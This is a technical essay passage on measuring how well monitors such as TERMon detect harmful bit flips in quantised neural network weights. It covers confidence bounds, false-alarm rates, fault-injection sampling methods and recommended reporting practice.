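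The check can also miss corrupted weights. If B holds the weights and one has already changed, both calculations use the wrong value and still agree, unless that value is infinity or NaN. Computing and storing the row sums of B while the weights are intact would let the same comparison detect large weight errors too.

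## Judging a detector when few corruptions are harmful

Sateesan and Dushku left INT8 and INT4 models out of their tests of TERMon because random flips harmed them too little. This was the right decision, because a detection rate is the share of harmful corruptions that a monitor catches, and nobody can measure it without any.

Accuracy over all trials can hide a detector's failure to catch harmful flips. If one flip in 500 were harmful, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right in 99.8% of single-flip trials.

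Sateesan and Dushku could have used the harmless INT8 models to measure how often TERMon flags a model whose weights have changed without harm, but they do not report that figure.

Harmless trials also put an upper bound on the share of a format's flips that are harmful. If the INT8 test used three sequences of 500 flips, as the FP32 and FP8 tests did, then none of 1,500 random flips ruined the model. If the harmful share is h, the chance of 1,500 harmless flips in a row is (1 − h)^1500, which is below 5% for any h above 0.2%. So at 95% confidence, fewer than about one INT8 flip in 500 is harmful in this network. If INT8 flips were harmful at the 0.65% rate estimated for NaN in E4M3, all 1,500 would be harmless only about once in 18,000 tries, so INT8 is safer here.

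The test does not show that an INT8 model is safe at 500 flips. If one flip in 500 were harmful, 63% of models would have collapsed by then, and the survival of three models is barely compatible with that rate.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

TERMon flagged every inference of all five harmful FP8 models. If it detects a share d of harmful corruptions, the chance of detecting five independent ones is d^5. This is below 5% when d is less than about 0.55, so five out of five supports only a detection rate above about 55%. The five models come from only three sequences, however, and three independent cases would support only a rate above about 37%.

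Testing each damaged model on 8,000 images measures that model's flag rate to within about a percentage point, but it does not show how often the detector would flag models with other faults, which may cause different damage.

For n independent cases without a miss, the bound is 0.05^(1/n):

| Harmful cases, all caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
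| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single miss raises the number needed for 95% from 59 to 93.

The rarer harmful flips are, the more random flips it takes to collect 59 of them. The table uses the harmful rates from earlier sections, some of which are rough estimates:

| Model | Harmful flips | Single-flip trials for 59 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 digit classifier | 1 in 63 | 3,700 |
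| E4M3 with absmax scaling | 1 in 154 | 9,100 |
| INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier | at most 1 in 500 | at least 29,500 |
| INT8 OPT-125M | 1 in 3.8 million | 220 million |
| INT8 Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 450 million | 27 billion |

At 8,000 images per trial, even the E4M3 test takes about 73 million inferences.

Flipping more bits per trial produces harmful cases in fewer trials. With 107 random flips, about half of E4M3 models would contain a NaN, so about 120 models would provide 59 harmful cases. This works because one NaN is enough to ruin the model and the other flips barely matter. In INT8, adding flips changes the kind of failure. A model with hundreds of thousands of flips may fail because many moderate errors add up, and a monitor that detects such widespread damage could still miss a single critical flip.

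NaN falls outside every normal range, so TERMon should flag any model whose class probabilities become NaN, unless the software first converts them to ordinary numbers. This argument is better than counting cases because it also covers NaN weights that nobody has tested. There is no comparable argument for INT8, so testers have to rely on the count.

### What share of alarms concern harm

An integrity check reports every flip. In an E4M3 model where 0.65% of flips are harmful, about one alarm in 150 is for a harmful flip. Repairing the model after every alarm is still worthwhile if 150 repairs cause less disruption than one ruined model left running until someone notices. This condition probably holds for a server that can reload its weights in seconds, but is less likely to hold for a satellite.

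A behavioural monitor ignores harmless flips but sometimes flags an intact model. TERMon flags 1.03% of the intact FP32 model's inferences, so a camera that labels ten images a second would get a false flag about every ten seconds. TERMon therefore raises an alarm only when it has flagged at least two of the last three inferences. If it flags each inference independently with probability p, there are three ways to get exactly two flags and one way to get three:

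P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For the intact model, p is 0.0103 and P is 3.2 × 10^−4. For the harmful model with the lowest flag rate, p is 0.665 and P is 0.74. The first alarm for that model comes after 3.2 inferences on average.

A false-alarm chance of 3.2 × 10^−4 sounds small, but every new inference completes another window of three. An intact model would run for about 4,800 inferences on average before its first false alarm, which is eight minutes at ten images a second. Sateesan and Dushku note that false alarms accumulate and suggest requiring four flags in six inferences. The same reasoning gives

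P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The stricter rule makes false alarms much rarer but takes longer to detect a harmful model:

| Rule | False alarm per window | Average wait for a false alarm | Wait at ten images a second | Weakest harmful case caught within 12 inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 4,800 inferences | 8 minutes | over 99% |
| Four of six | 1.7 × 10^−7 | 9.2 million inferences | 11 days | 93.6% |

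Whether most alarms are false also depends on how often harmful faults occur. Suppose the camera stores its weights in E4M3 and suffers one random flip a month. The chance of a harmful flip on a given day is 0.65% divided by 30, or 0.022%. With the four-of-six rule, an intact model has at least one false alarm on about 9% of days, and a harmful flip almost always triggers an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a day with an alarm is a day with a harmful flip:

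P(harm | alarm) = 0.00022 / (0.00022 + 0.09 × 0.99978) ≈ 0.0024

About one in 400 of the monitor's alarm days would involve a harmful flip, compared with one in 150 of the integrity check's alarms. At this flip rate, the monitor would raise nearly three alarms a month and the integrity check one, so the monitor would cause more unnecessary alarms than the check it is supposed to improve on. Most of the monitor's alarm days would involve a harmful flip only if the camera suffered more than about 13 flips a day.

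Alarms would be much more reliable on a device that labels one image a minute. The four-of-six rule would give a false alarm about once in 17 years, while a harmful flip would occur about once in 13 years, so slightly more than half of the alarms would be real. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on the number of inferences per flip as well as on its flag rates.

A busy device could use a longer window, because a weight fault lasts until someone repairs it. In 100 inferences, TERMon would flag the intact model about once and the weakest harmful model about 66 times. If the flags were independent, a rule that required 30 flags in 100 inferences would almost never raise a false alarm or miss a harmful model.

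False flags probably aren't independent in practice. Successive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so an unusual scene that triggers one false flag will probably trigger more. Suppose the overall flag rate is still 1.03%, but 90% of flagged frames are followed by another flagged frame. False flags then come in runs averaging ten frames, and a new run starts about every 970 frames. About 73% of runs reach four frames, so the four-of-six rule gives a false alarm about every 1,300 frames instead of every 9.2 million. Even requiring 30 flags in 100 frames would give a false alarm about every half hour at ten frames a second.

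The CIFAR-10 test images are unrelated photographs, so this effect cannot appear in the published flag rates. Sateesan and Dushku say that anyone choosing a rule should test it on ordered clean traces, which are an intact model's inferences in their original order. They say the choice should also specify how long the monitor has to run and when it resets after an alarm.

Similar frames can also delay true alarms. The FP32 model with a flag rate of 66.5% might receive a long run of images that its fault does not affect. This delay matters less because the model probably labels those images correctly.

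### Finding harmful cases without waiting for them

Testers usually flip a random sample of bits and estimate the failure rate from it. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, showed how to calculate the sample size for a given margin of error. With N possible faults, a margin e and a failure probability p, it is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

where t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. When nobody knows p, the usual choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

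Once the number of possible faults, N, is large, it hardly affects how many injections are needed. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, needed 9,039 injections for a layer with 153,600 possible faults and 9,604 for one with 205 million. They also warn that each network needs its own analysis, because even updating the weights could change the result.

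A margin of one percentage point is too wide for rare failures, because an estimate of 0.65% would mean only that the true rate is between 0 and 1.65%. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same objection to larger margins and propose sampling in rounds, using the failure rate observed so far to decide how many more faults to inject. For the FP8 CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 4.8 million bits, a margin of 0.1 percentage points requires about 800,000 injections if the assumed failure rate p is 0.5, but only about 25,000 if p is 0.0065.

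Those 25,000 flips would include about 160 harmful ones, which is plenty for testing a monitor, but nearly all the computing time would go to harmless flips.

Sampling each bit position separately is more efficient. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) point out that the sample-size formula assumes the same failure probability for every fault. That assumption is acceptable for estimating an overall rate but not for comparing layers or bits. They checked their method against a test of all 17.2 million stuck-bit faults in ResNet-20, which took 37 days. A single random sample of 16,625 faults put only 27 in the first layer, and its margin of error per layer averaged 1.57 points, above the target of one. Sampling every bit position in every layer, with more faults where a flip changes the weights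 more, used 207,837 faults (1.2% of the total) and reduced the average margin to 0.08 points.

*Bi-LORD* (Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues, 2025) injected 600 faults at each of the 32 bit positions of an FP32 LeNet-5 digit classifier. At least half of the bit-30 faults seriously reduced accuracy, while faults in the other bits had little or no effect. At that rate, it takes about 120 bit-30 flips to produce 59 harmful cases, compared with about 3,700 flips of randomly chosen bits.

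The results then need reweighting, because only one random flip in 32 hits bit 30. If half of those flips are harmful, one random flip in 64 is harmful, which is almost exactly the rate the 2019 study found by flipping every bit of a digit classifier.

Detection rates need the same correction. In the digit classifier that Pranto and colleagues retrained, about 93% of harmful sign and exponent flips were in the top exponent bit, bit 30. Suppose a monitor catches all of those but only a fifth of the other harmful ones. Its detection rate would be 100% in a test that flipped only bit 30, but about 94% for random harmful flips in the sign and exponent bits.

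In E4M3, a program can list the weights that are one bit flip away from NaN and flip the bit that turns each into NaN. Testers should also sample the remaining flips, in case some of them do harm without producing a NaN.

*ISimDL* (2023) applies importance sampling, a more general version of this idea, to neural networks. It injects more faults where they are expected to have larger effects. Estimating a rate for random flips then requires weighting each result by its probability under random sampling divided by its probability in the test.

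*TreeFI* samples by the weight's value as well as by layer and bit position. The number of faults in interval k is proportional to

W_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k))

where W_k is the share of weights in the interval and r_k is a risk score from 0 to 1, based on how much a flip changes the number. The overall failure rate is the sum of each interval's measured rate times W_k. For the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier, this took 79,426 injections and an hour and a half. An older method took 753,050 injections and over 14 hours, and the two sets of estimates differed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average.

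But *TreeFI*'s formula is a poor way to collect harmful flips, which a detector test needs most. It assigns few injections to intervals where r_k is close to 1, because a few are enough to confirm that nearly all flips there do harm. *TreeFI*'s experiments also cover only FP32.

None of this helps much with INT8. If all the critical bits in OPT-125M are sign bits, like the ones Liu and Chen isolated, sampling only sign bits raises the chance of picking a critical bit from one in 3.8 million to about one in 470,000.

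Liu and Chen's method of finding those bits is more promising. They started with random trials that had collapsed and repeatedly narrowed down the set of flips until single flips remained. About one trial in 19 collapsed, and narrowing a trial's roughly 204,000 flips to one by repeated halving takes about 18 tests. If a single flip causes each collapse, finding one harmful case therefore takes about 37 tests, and finding 59 takes about 2,200 instead of 220 million. The flips are still random, since nobody chose them for their effect. But the ones that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M all affected weights with the same input channel, so a monitor that catches them may not do as well on another model.

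### Chosen flips as test cases

Searching for damaging flips is another way to get harmful cases in 8-bit models. *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026) ranks a language model's parameters by a mix of size and gradient, which measures how strongly a small change affects the model's error. A learning program then adds flips to a list and removes them, looking for short lists that cause a large drop in accuracy. On three 8-bit language models, this method reached what the paper calls 91.7% fault coverage with 847 test cases in 187 hours, while random injection reached 65.3% with 120,000 test cases in 1,000 hours.

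These cases are suitable for testing a detector against attackers, who run similar searches, but less so for estimating how well it would catch accidental damage, because the search determines which kinds of failure the test contains. Khalil and colleagues flipped only the most significant bit, and only in parameters near the top of their ranking.

The two kinds of harmful flip may overlap. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so ranking weights by gradient favours those with large inputs, where Liu and Chen found critical bits. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and a sign-bit flip in INT8 moves the weight by 128 steps.

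Abumandour and colleagues found a stronger reason for caution. For each random flip, they measured the share of the network's activations that changed by more than a tenth and the damage to accuracy or perplexity. In seven of the eight models, flips in biases and other high-precision values tended to do more damage when they changed a larger share of activations. The exception was DS-CNN, where nearly all such flips were so destructive that the damage varied little. But in quantised weights, the rare damaging flips were not reliably the ones that changed the most activations.

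Bias flips are convenient test cases because a random one usually ruins an INT8 image classifier. A monitor that detects widespread changes in activations would probably perform well on them, but it could miss a harmful flip in an INT8 weight that changes only a few activations. Measuring the largest activation might catch some of those weight flips, but this would need to be tested on them directly.

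The same doubt applies to *BARE-AI*'s results for INT8 image classifiers. The monitor detected attacks that had already cut accuracy to a third or less, which is little evidence of whether it would detect a single random flip that hits a critical bit.

### Why average accuracy misleads

After 200 flips in the CIFAR-10 experiment, one FP8 model had gained 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, another had lost 0.2 and the third had lost 73.8. The average loss of 24.6 points is far from all three results.

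The average is even more misleading for single flips. If 0.65% of flips cause a 74-point loss and the rest cause none, the average loss is about half a point, although no single flip has that effect. The average is also unstable, because a study with 100 single-flip trials has a 52% chance of including no harmful flip and therefore reporting no loss.

Perplexity makes this worse because it has no upper limit. The worst of the 500 OPT-125M trials reached 6,442, compared with the model's normal 25, and by itself raises the average of all 500 by about 13. The median hardly changes, so it gives no sign of the 26 failures.

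Poor interpretation of fault experiments is an old problem. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) identified three mistakes that were widespread in studies of fault-tolerant software, including papers from well-known conferences. For neural networks, a useful report would include:

- the threshold for harm, and the number of independent trials on each side of it, with a confidence interval (26 failures in 500 trials means a failure rate of roughly 3.5% to 7.5%)
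- the median and worst results alongside any average
- the detection rate among harmful corruptions only, with the number of independent cases behind it
- the flag rate on intact models and on benign corruptions, using inputs in a realistic order
- separate results for random and chosen flips
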